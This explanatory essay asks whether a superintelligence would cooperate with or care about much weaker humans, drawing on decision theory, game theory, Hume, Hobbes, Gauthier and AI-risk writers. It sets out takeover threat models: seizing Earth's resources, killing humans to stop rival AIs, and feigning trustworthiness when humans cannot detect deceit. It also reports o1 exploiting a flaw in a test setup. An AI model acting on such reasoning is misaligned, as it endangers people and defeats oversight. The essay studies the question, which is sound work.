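# Would a superintelligence be altruistic or cooperative toward humans far weaker than itself?

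## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how such a system would treat humanity once it no longer had to fear people or bargain with them. Some expect it to cooperate, because cooperation benefits even the strong. Others hope it would care about people for their own sake, either because great intelligence brings moral insight or because training on human examples left some kindness in it. Pessimists expect neither cooperation nor care, and think an AI with goals unrelated to human welfare would, without malice, take the land, energy and matter that humans live on because it had other uses for them.

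These views may all predict the same good behaviour while the AI is weak, but they differ on what it will do once it is strong enough to do as it likes. The terms therefore need to be defined carefully.

### Care and cooperation

"Intelligence" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used it to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, preferred the word "efficiency", and defined a superhuman AI as one that would outdo even the ablest person at everything, or nearly everything, from research and novel-writing to managing staff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reserve "superintelligence" in the strict sense for systems that vastly exceed all humans. The strict sense matters most here, because antagonizing humans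 might still be dangerous for an AI with only a slight lead. None of these definitions includes wisdom or benevolence, and adding them would be a mistake, because if intelligence included kindness by definition, the question would already be answered.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* normally uses the word only for behaviour that aims to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Intrinsic altruism therefore means caring about another's welfare for its own sake, even when this brings no gain. Instrumental cooperation means treating others well because it serves one's other goals, and stopping when it no longer does.

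One act can have both altruistic and self-interested motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who slows down near playing children because she cares about them, and who also knows that she could be punished for reckless driving. She would still slow down if there were no police, but a driver who cared only about avoiding punishment would speed up. With a patrol car in view, nobody could tell the two drivers apart.

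Bostrom describes an AI version of that second driver, whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It promotes human welfare as long as that is the best way to get more decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, its behaviour takes "a sinister turn", even though nothing in the agent has changed except its estimate of which action will produce more decimals.

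An agent can value something about humans without caring how humans fare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student devoted to James Joyce's *Ulysses* as a supreme achievement of the mind, and says this devotion is not altruism. A superintelligence might preserve human literature, or a few humans as specimens, for similar reasons. Altruism can also do harm, since a benefactor may be wrong about what is good for the people it means to help.

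### The power gap

The power differential between two parties is the gap between what they can do to each other, including what each can take, prevent or punish. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses "power" more broadly to mean the ability to influence outcomes in the world. In that sense, one party's power need not come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would give way to anyone who suggested something else, so each of them has absolute power over the order. Once the parties want different things and will not defer, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because one side can get its way only if the other cannot stop it.

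The gap between an AI and humanity could open along three lines, and not necessarily at the same speed.

- **Force** is what each side can seize, destroy or defend.
- **Knowledge** is what each side can predict, discover and conceal. It bears on punishment as well, because a party that cannot detect a theft cannot punish it, however well armed it is.
- **Dependence** is how much worse off each side would be without the other.

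An early superintelligence might have power over human workers and still need them for physical work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AI without capable robots would act on the physical world through humans or through simple remote-controlled machines such as drones. Better robots could end that dependence without making the AI more intelligent. The argument that a superintelligence would cooperate because it needs people therefore rests on its dependence, and showing that it knows more than people do is not enough to refute it.

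### Two claims about goals

Much of the pessimism rests on two claims that later sections test. One is the orthogonality thesis. In Bostrom's formulation, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant AI could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unworkably complex. The remaining claim is about which agents could exist, not how likely people are to build them. Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence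 that values human welfare, though he thinks one that wants only to calculate pi would probably be easier to make. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis on the grounds that it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Omohundro (2007) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*. He described "drives" that would appear in any sufficiently advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted", among them self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He also expected almost all such systems to protect their present goals from change, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. For example, an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand has reason to avoid being destroyed, since it could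 then no longer count, and to acquire more computers so that it can count faster. The same reasoning implies a danger to humans, since they might threaten the agent's plans and their bodies are physical resources it could use.

If both claims hold, intelligence alone does not guarantee concern for humans, and an agent without such concern would often have a reason to take what humans have. The two claims do not establish how often it would have such a reason or how strong that reason would be.

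### A decision rule

It helps to have one simple formula in which the various arguments can be seen to disagree. The rule below is an expository device and no theory of how an AI would actually decide. An agent spares human interests when

**w·B + I ≥ C**

- **w** is the weight that the agent gives human welfare for its own sake.
- **B** is the human welfare at stake.
- **I** is the instrumental gain from sparing humans: the work they do, the goods they trade, the fight and the punishment that the agent avoids.
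- **C** is the cost of sparing them: the land, energy and matter that the agent forgoes, and the risk that humans later get in its way.

All the terms are measured in units of whatever the agent counts as success, and w converts human welfare into those units. An intrinsic altruist has a w above zero, while a purely instrumental cooperator has a w of zero and behaves well exactly as long as I is at least as large as C.

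Suppose that B = 1000, C = 2 and I = 5. An agent with w = 0 cares nothing for humans but spares them anyway, because 5 is more than 2. Suppose the agent then becomes powerful enough to do most human work itself and has little to fear from human resistance, so that I drops to 1. It would now spare humans only if w × 1000 + 1 were at least 2, which requires a w of at least 0.001. Whenever C is larger than I, the weight required is (C − I)/B. The figures are invented, but by this formula a very slight concern for humans is enough if they stand to lose vastly more than the agent stands to gain.

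Greater power usually lowers I, because a stronger agent needs less help, is less vulnerable to retaliation and can conceal more. It may also lower C relative to the agent's resources. Leaving Earth to humans would mean giving up nearly everything for an AI confined to Earth, but only a tiny fraction of what it has for an AI with the resources of a galaxy. If C fell to 0.5 and I fell to 0, the required weight would be 0.0005, half of what it was in the example above, so humans would need less goodwill from the AI even though they had nothing left to offer it.

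Whether C really falls like this depends on how the agent values extra resources. If each further unit of matter is worth less to it than the last, it gives up less by leaving Earth alone as its holdings grow. But an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the billionth as much as the first, loses the same number by sparing Earth however much it owns elsewhere. For that agent, C shrinks only as a share of its wealth, which does not make the loss matter less to it. Technology may even raise C, because, as Bostrom points out, the value of resources depends on the uses available for them, and with mature technology basic matter and energy could serve almost any goal. So the argument that a superintelligence will be rich enough to be kind and the argument that it will be too strong to need to be are both about how power changes the terms of the rule, and neither can be assumed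 correct.

If w and I are both zero, the agent has no reason to spare humans, and no fall in C is enough to protect them unless C reaches zero. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use further resources to check the count, and then to check the check. Each round is worth less than the one before but still worth something, so the agent carries on as long as no other action scores higher.

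Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the pessimistic case. They argue that a sufficiently superior AI would benefit greatly from disempowering humanity, and that doing so should be easy and therefore take few resources. In terms of the rule, C is high and I is low. This is a serious argument about an agent whose w is near zero, but it has much less force against an agent with a substantial w. A misaligned AI could be either, since "misaligned" means only that its goals differ from what its makers intended. Thorstad (2026) remarks in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would qualify as misaligned.

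Thorstad thinks the usual case for instrumental convergence conflates the claim that power helps with many goals with two stronger claims, that many agents would pursue it and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To reach the catastrophic conclusion, one has to show that an AI would lack such competing values or override them. He gives two ways this could happen. Under "catastrophic underweighting", the agent assigns far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment (a low w). Under "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so strongly that achievable progress on it outweighs the harm to humans (a C large enough to do this even when w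 is reasonably high). He thinks the leading arguments do not show that real systems would go wrong this badly in either way.

That objection is fair against anyone who treats convergence as a proof of doom, but it leaves the weaker claim standing, and Tarsney formalises that claim. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He describes each position the agent might occupy by the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it offers. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still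 predict what such an agent would prefer.

The prediction becomes stronger as the agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Even near-absolute power would tempt most agents of this kind, unless they already expected to do very well without it or the attempt meant giving up a great deal. A wide power gap therefore lowers I and also puts the agent in the situation where the convergence argument is most predictive. However, Tarsney does not claim that actual AIs would have anything like random goals, and every argument for a positive w is a reason to think they would not.

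### What the rule leaves out

Some agents refrain from harm without weighing what they would gain or lose by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes moral motives from altruistic ones with the example of a man who returns a borrowed book on time because he promised to, and who need not be thinking of the lender's welfare. An AI might follow the rule "do not kill" in the same way. One could fit this into the formula by treating killing as infinitely bad, but that would misdescribe an agent that never makes the calculation. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse to seek it even where doing so would maximise expected utility, in which case no means is certain to attract every agent. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. A rule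 against killing also protects only what it covers, so an AI that always obeyed it might still take the farmland.

The formula also measures only welfare, and people care about more than their welfare. The same encyclopedia entry describes a mother who holds back advice she thinks would benefit her adult son, because she respects his right to run his own life. A superintelligence with a high w but no such respect might manage people's lives for them, keeping them very comfortable but giving them no say.

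An altruist that cares about everyone might decline to spare humans for altruistic reasons, because the same resources could do more good for other minds. Bostrom notes that a mature civilisation could turn basic resources into life, including simulated lives and civilisations. Suppose an agent gives every being's welfare a weight of 0.01, ten times the weight required in the earlier example. Sparing humans preserves 1000 units of welfare, which the agent values at 10. If the same resources could support other minds with 5000 units of welfare, it values that use at 50. Without an instrumental gain to make up the difference, it would spare humans only if it were partial to them, perhaps through a special regard for beings who already exist or something like the gratitude people feel toward those who raised them.

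## Why cooperation for mutual advantage depends on rough equality

People who care little for one another still keep promises and leave each other's property alone, because each does better among neighbours who do the same. An AI with no concern for humans might treat them well for that reason too. The philosopher David Hume explained why this reason no longer applies when one side is very weak. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species living among humans that was rational but so inferior in body and mind that it could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment", however badly we provoked it. Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to use these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would have no property rights against us and would keep their possessions only as long as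 we allowed it.

### Humanity and justice

Hume uses "justice" more narrowly than people do today, to mean mostly respecting property and keeping agreements. Humanity is the natural feeling that leads someone to relieve a stranger's distress. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume wrote that justice arises from "artifice or contrivance". He considered a man who has borrowed money and must decide whether to return it. Self-interest gives the man no reason to return it if he can safely keep it. Concern for the public gives him none if the loan was secret, and kindness toward the lender gives him none if the lender is his enemy, or a miser who would never spend the money. Yet he still ought to pay. Hume concluded that the duty comes from a convention, which people keep up because they are all better off with it.

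If the convention rests on its usefulness, the duty to follow it should lapse where it is useless, and Hume accepted that it does. With unlimited abundance, nobody would bother to divide up goods. After a shipwreck, it is no crime to grab whatever keeps you afloat. The powerless species is another such case, because the strong suffer no inconvenience from ignoring its claims.

In the decision rule, humaneness is part of w, the weight given to human welfare, while justice in Hume's sense is part of I, the instrumental gain. A humane AI might house and feed everyone on a stretch of coast but still move them inland because it wanted the coast. Justice could protect them from this by giving them a right to the land, so that they could refuse to move.

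Hume's own examples suggest that humanity is a poor substitute for justice. He wrote that superiority over the peoples he called Indians had tempted Europeans to treat them like animals, throwing off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His other example suggests that a weak group can sometimes win protection by dividing the strong. He thought that men acting together had everywhere had the physical force to keep women in subjection, but that women had commonly managed to "break the confederacy" and gain a share of the rights.

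Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the *Treatise* did not list equality of power among the conditions of justice, and she thinks Hume added it after reflecting on the position of women. She also suggests a charitable reading of the passage, in which the conventions of the strong might happen to restrain their treatment of the weak but cannot be depended on to do so. For instance, children make no laws, but they have rights under laws that adults agree on. Several powerful AIs might likewise adopt rules that protected humans. Humans would then be safe as long as the rules lasted, but they would have no way to make the AIs keep them.

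### Why even the strong have wanted peace

A century before Hume, Thomas Hobbes based his case for peace on everyone's vulnerability. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that people are nearly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger. So nobody can be safe through strength alone, and the fear of death gives even the strong a reason to accept common rules.

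Hobbes argues that equality leads to conflict before it gives anyone a reason to make peace. Rivals of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they both want. Each expects to be attacked, so each has reason to strike first and to keep subduing others until nobody left can endanger him. An AI only moderately stronger than humanity could be in this position, because if humans could still hurt it, it would have a reason to bargain with them but also a reason to disarm them while it could. Their capacity to fight back therefore raises both I and C. Hobbes's solution was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, and it isn't obvious who could be that power between humans and an AI.

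Hobbes also considered what would follow if someone were not vulnerable at all. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, he argued that people gave up their natural right to rule over one another because none of them could enforce it. If there had been a man of "Power Irresistible", there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes was explaining God's right to govern, but the reasoning applies to any agent that powerful. He allowed that such a ruler might choose to defend his subjects, but nothing in the argument for mutual agreement would require it.

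### Patience and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory lets us calculate how much vulnerability is enough for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S, where T > R > P > S. In a single round, a party gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested parties both defect and get P, although both would prefer R.

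Repetition can change this, because a party that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose that each side cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain one round later counts against the same gain now. Permanent cooperation is then worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). So cooperation pays at least as well if

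**R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ)**

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

**δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)**

The top of the fraction is what a party gains in the round when it cheats. The bottom is that gain plus R−P, the amount it loses in each later round. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a party that values the next round at least half as much as this one has reason to cooperate.

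Unequal parties may have different values of P. If cooperation with humanity broke down, a strong AI might still do fairly well by doing the work itself or taking what it wanted. If the AI's T stays at 5 and its R at 3, its threshold changes with P as follows.

| What the AI gets per round after the breakdown (P) | Lowest δ at which it keeps cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
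| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | none |

At P = 3 the formula requires δ = 1, which rules out any agent that discounts the future. Above 3, the AI prefers breakdown to cooperation. A superintelligence might be patient because it could expect to exist for a very long time, but patience favors cooperation only while P is below R. Once P is above R, a patient AI has more reason to end the arrangement, because it cares more about the better rounds that would follow. P depends largely on what human work is worth to the AI, which is the subject of Thompson's economic models.

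An AI that knew more than humans would have less reason to cooperate even if P stayed at 1. The derivation assumes humans notice a defection at once. If they need k rounds to notice, the AI collects T in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With the original payoffs and a delay of ten rounds, the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.93.

The chance that the relationship will end acts like impatience. An AI might give the future full weight but think that each round brings a 60 per cent chance that it will stop needing humans, after which its payoffs will be the same whether or not it has cheated. It would then behave like an agent with a δ of 0.4, and with P = 1 it would defect. Other powerful agents could impose the punishment that humans cannot, if they cared how the AI had treated humans or took that treatment as a sign of how it would treat the agents themselves.

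### What each side could get without a deal

Even where an agreement would benefit both sides, the terms depend on how well each could do without one. John Nash, a mathematician, proposed a solution to this problem in 1950 that economists still use. Each side has a disagreement point, meaning what it gets if no agreement is reached, and the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over those points. Suppose that an AI and humanity have 100 units to divide, and that each values every unit equally. If the AI receives x and its disagreement point is a, while humanity's is b, they maximise

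**(x − a)(100 − x − b)**

This product is largest when each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever is left over.

- With disagreement points of (0, 0), neither side gets anything without a deal, and they split the total **50/50**.
- With (80, 0), the AI can secure 80 alone. Only 20 units remain to share, so the split is **90/10**.
- With (100, 0), the AI can secure everything. No division makes it better off, and there is **nothing to bargain over**.

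The AI could get the 80 by force if it were able to seize all 100 units but the fight would destroy 20 of them. Humanity then gets 10, which is half of the damage it could do. Being useful helps humanity in the same way as being able to resist. If the AI could take 100 units without a fight, but human cooperation would raise the total to 120, the AI would get 110 and humanity 10. Hume's powerless creatures can neither resist nor add anything, so they get nothing.

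In this model, a richer AI would not be more generous. If the total grew from 100 units to a million while the damage humans could do stayed at 20, humanity's share would still be 10. Wealth might make an AI more generous if it cared even slightly about humans, but an AI that only bargains would have no reason to offer more.

Nash's solution also assumes that both sides can bind themselves to the agreement. Suppose they agree on a 50/50 split while they are equals, and the AI then becomes able to secure 80 by itself. If nothing binds it, it does better by breaking the agreement. Humans who foresaw this would have reason to distrust the original offer, or to stop the AI from gaining power while they still could, which brings back Hobbes's problem of the first strike.

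### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

One answer to the problem of broken agreements is to become the kind of agent that keeps them. David Gauthier developed this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which defends morality as a rational constraint on pursuing one's own interest. That sounds paradoxical if being rational just means maximising one's interest. Gauthier starts from the fact that when each person directly pursues their own interest, the outcome is often worse for everyone than some alternative.

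Gauthier contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act that is best for itself, so it breaks an agreement when doing so benefits it. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas if the other party is disposed to do the same. As Darwall summarises Gauthier, people will often be able to make such agreements *only* if they are disposed to keep them. Others will not trust a known cheat, so the cheat never gets the chance to benefit. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh explains that it is rational to acquire the disposition to keep agreements, because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with others, and that once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

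All of this depends on whether others can read one's disposition. With the same payoffs as before, a cheat gets 1 when a constrained maximiser detects it and refuses to cooperate, and 5 when undetected. If the chance of detection is d, the cheat averages 5 − 4d. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 3 each, so cheating is the worse policy if d is above 0.5. This threshold is the same fraction as before, (T−R)/(T−P), but it now applies to the chance of detection instead of patience. If humans could see through an AI's pretence only 30 per cent of the time, the cheat would average 3.8, and a purely self-interested AI would do better by pretending to be trustworthy than by being so. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. That assumption is much less safe for an agent that understands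 humans far better than they understand it.

MacIntosh's second step is open to an objection even if dispositions are perfectly visible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man whose house is invaded by a robber who threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Similarly, an AI might have good reason to become a promise-keeper today without having good reason to keep its promises tomorrow. It could avoid this problem by changing its goals so that it valued keeping its word, but then it would no longer cooperate purely for advantage.

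Even if Gauthier is right on both points, his argument leaves the weakest unprotected. A constrained maximiser limits itself only where a mutually beneficial agreement is possible. Otherwise, as Darwall puts it, a person should "simply maximize individual utility". Suppose an AI gets 10 units of utility by cooperating with a village and 12 by clearing the village for a power plant. If the villagers cannot offer it another 2 units, no agreement with them is worth making, and the AI can clear the village without breaking any agreement. Making the AI's disposition easier to read would not protect the villagers, because it would only show them that the AI had no reason to spare them.

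Gauthier does restrict how the strong may enter a bargain. Under what he calls the Lockean proviso, a party may not improve its own position by worsening another's, so gains from coercion do not count toward its disagreement point. For example, if an AI could produce 60 units alone, humans could produce 20 alone, and together they could produce 100, the AI would have to bargain from (60, 20) even if it could seize all 100. They would then divide the 20 units gained by cooperating evenly, for a split of 70/30. (Gauthier used his own bargaining rule in place of Nash's, but the two agree in a case this simple.) The proviso would help humans a great deal, but the AI has no reason to accept it, since doing so would leave it with 30 fewer units than seizing everything. An agent that accepts a loss that large for the sake of fairness already has the moral motives that the argument was supposed to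 derive.

### Barry's objection

The political philosopher Brian Barry criticized the whole approach, which he called "justice as mutual advantage", in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He argued that people ordinarily think justice matters most when power is very unequal, so a theory under which it stops applying then is hardly a theory of justice. Under such a theory, people too severely disabled to contribute would have no claims, and neither would future generations, who can do nothing for the living. Barry preferred "justice as impartiality", under which rules are just if no one could reasonably reject them, regardless of bargaining power.

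One reply from contractarians, who base morality on agreement, is that the agreement is hypothetical. Eggers notes in *A challenge to contractarianism* that critics often assume the theory must exclude small children, comatose patients and animals because they cannot consent. But Gauthier and others ask what parties *would* agree to, so being unable to sign a contract does not by itself exclude anyone. This answers the critics' complaint well, but it does little for Hume's creatures, who could sign a contract. Their problem is that they have nothing to offer, and Gauthier's hypothetical bargainers know their own strengths and weaknesses.

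A contractarian could instead suppose that the parties bargain without knowing who they will turn out to be, as John Rawls did with the "veil of ignorance" in *A Theory of Justice*. An AI that might find itself in the position of a human would want humans protected. But this protection depends on the veil, and an AI that knows it is the stronger party needs some reason to bargain as though it didn't. A more modest reply, close to Hume's own position, is that agreement explains only the duties equals owe each other, and compassion accounts for the duties owed to the powerless.

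Barry objects that power should not settle what is just. This is a strong objection to Gauthier's theory as an account of what people owe each other, but it doesn't weaken the theory as a prediction of what a self-interested AI would do. An AI with a w of zero can agree that it has acted unjustly and continue anyway. Barry's objection gives humans no extra protection unless the AI cares about justice in his sense.

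### Arvan's New Control Problem

Marcus Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, applies Hume's and Rawls's circumstances of justice to AI. In these circumstances, the parties live at the same time and in the same territory, have powers similar enough that none can dominate the rest, and have roughly similar needs, interests and failings of judgment. Arvan thinks these conditions are probably necessary for justice, given what people are like, but they don't guarantee it, since human societies largely meet them and are still deeply unjust. He thinks tyrannies have tended to fall in the long run because no human being is vastly superior to all the others.

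Arvan is concerned with AIs that understand moral values much as humans do and have a human-like moral psychology. Some researchers hope that such systems would be safer than ones that follow fixed rules. Arvan replies that they would probably inherit human selfishness and weakness of will along with human morality, and might combine these flaws with far greater abilities, including the ability to predict and manipulate people. They would also plausibly be conscious persons with moral claims like those of humans, so the usual aim of keeping humans in control would be suspect. If people fitted these AIs with kill switches, they would be tempted to abuse that power. If they built AIs that could not even object, they would have made what Arvan calls "thought-slaves". The New Control Problem is how to ensure that neither side unjustly dominates the other.

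Arvan considers four ways to restore something like equality, and doubts all of them.

- **Implants that make both humans and AIs treat each other fairly.** Many people would refuse them, and forcing them on anyone would be very controversial.
- **Limits on how intelligent the AIs may become, or confinement to controlled environments.** If the AIs are persons, it may be unjust to decide how capable they are allowed to be.
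- **Enhancing humans to match them.** This could start an arms race in capabilities.
- **Mass surveillance of the AIs.** The same question arises of whether it is just to do this to persons.

Arvan's pessimism depends on the assumption that the AI shares human failings. An AI that reliably cared about people and was never tempted to exploit them would not need an equal to restrain it. Parents have enormous power over infants and mostly treat them well, so inequality does not always lead to abuse, though parental love is a form of care and has little to do with mutual advantage. Arvan has also argued elsewhere that human morality grows out of prudence, because people dislike unfair treatment and their reactions make fairness worthwhile in the long run. He argues that we could expect AIs built on this model to behave fairly. But these incentives depend on what others can do in response, so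 a large enough difference in power would weaken them too.

### Legitimate authority over the less capable

Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether an AI that governed people could have legitimate authority, even if it treated them humanely. He argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of governors and governed. Voters who delegate decisions to a central bank know less about money than the bankers do, but they can follow the bankers' reasons, judge the results and take the power back. But a superintelligence would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it.

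Rost tests a superintelligence with limited governing powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), non-domination, subsidiarity (leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them) and institutional resilience. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these by limiting the AI's remit and making the system more resilient. He thinks the other two require new political theory, because citizens could not understand the reasons for the AI's decisions and would always be less capable than it. Checks that normally work independently would also fail together, because they would all depend on humans' ability to oversee the AI. Rost admits that his standard is demanding, and existing institutions do not fully meet all six requirements either.

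The problem of domination would remain even if the AI never harmed anyone. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, Hume's creatures would be unfree even if their masters treated them gently. The most promising model Rost finds is the fiduciary, such as a guardian or trustee, who must act in other people's interest even if they did not choose him. But a fiduciary's authority has to be revocable, and humans could revoke an AI's authority only if they could tell that it had failed them and were strong enough to remove it.

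## Whether trade or human output would give it reason to spare humans

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because they made things it wanted. How well this would protect them depends on what their work is worth to the AI compared with other uses of the land and energy they use. Optimists often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

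### Comparative advantage

The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far better at both. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, while the person could make only one. Suppose the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person then gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

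However, the AI would gain much more by taking the person's energy. It could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spent on one. Trading saves the AI 10 joules, while stealing gains it 10,000. If the AI lost only the trade when a theft failed, theft would be worth trying whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. Fear of punishment could make the AI demand better odds, but then the person's protection would come from the threat of punishment rather than from trade.

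David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817, using English cloth and Portuguese wine to compare trade with self-sufficiency. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this comparison makes sense only if each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. A dictator of England who had conquered Portugal would still want the Portuguese to do the work they were relatively best at, but how well they lived would depend on what he wanted for them. Europeans could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but they may have gained more by taking it.

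### The price of a little sunlight

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who could use it, because being rich doesn't make him want to.

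Humans might offer the AI something in exchange for the sunlight. The AI would gain from the trade only if it valued what they offered more than the light and could not get the same thing using less light. It could instead use the sunlight itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could. The usual comparative advantage calculation assumes that both parties' labour continues to exist. Horses could still work after the car was invented, but it was not always profitable to buy them enough hay to live on.

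Comparative advantage gives a reason to think that the decision rule's I, the instrumental gain from sparing humans, is above zero. It doesn't show that I is as large as C, which is what the superintelligence would give up by sparing them, including everything they need to stay alive.

How much an AI would give up by sparing humans depends on the kind of life it leaves them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts would keep all eight billion people's bodies going. This is only about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI could therefore give up far less by keeping everyone alive than by leaving the planet as it is, though perhaps not in conditions that anyone would choose.

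Yudkowsky's argument also needs an AI that wants all the sunlight it can get, since one that wanted only a few gigawatts would have no use for the rest. He thinks companies would go on to build more tenacious AIs because these solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 had to break into failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the testing setup, started the program itself and had it output the answer. This shows that an AI can be very persistent at a task, but a persistent AI might still stop when the task is done. However, a single insatiable AI would be enough to endanger humans if the others let it take the sunlight.

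### Delay and the risk of a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what else an AI with no interest in humans would lose by sparing them. Such an AI could both harvest the Sun and burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel, as long as each gave more energy than it took to collect. The extra energy would help it expand into space sooner. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would permanently lose some by waiting.

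Humans could also build another superintelligence, which might threaten the AI even if they themselves did not. Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than watching all of them well enough to prevent this. He doesn't expect their usefulness to save them either. People keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. A sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in human bodies into a better trading partner, or into a machine that did the work without payment.

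The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, thought these drawbacks were real but tiny. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and an advanced civilisation could guard against human troublemaking using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent police officers for each human would use little energy compared with what humans need to live.

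If these guesses are right, the decision rule requires only a tiny weight on humans, but the AI that Soares describes gives them none.

Christiano was more worried about AIs that were fighting each other. A delay of a few days hardly matters to an AI with no competitors, but the same delay could determine which of two rivals gets most of the galaxy. An AI at war might therefore strip Earth quickly, even though it would have spared the planet in peacetime.

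### Thompson's four cases

The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that a selfish AI would often have reason not to take everything. He assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. He then makes the humans weaker in each successive case.

Suppose humans can still punish the AI for stealing their zinc. The AI would most like to steal it without being punished, but it would rather buy the zinc than steal it and be punished. Humans will punish the AI only if they would lose less by doing so than by tolerating the theft. If they would lose 10 units from the theft and 4 from recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they won't, so the AI will steal. Humans might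 therefore have to tolerate many small thefts even when they are able to punish the AI.

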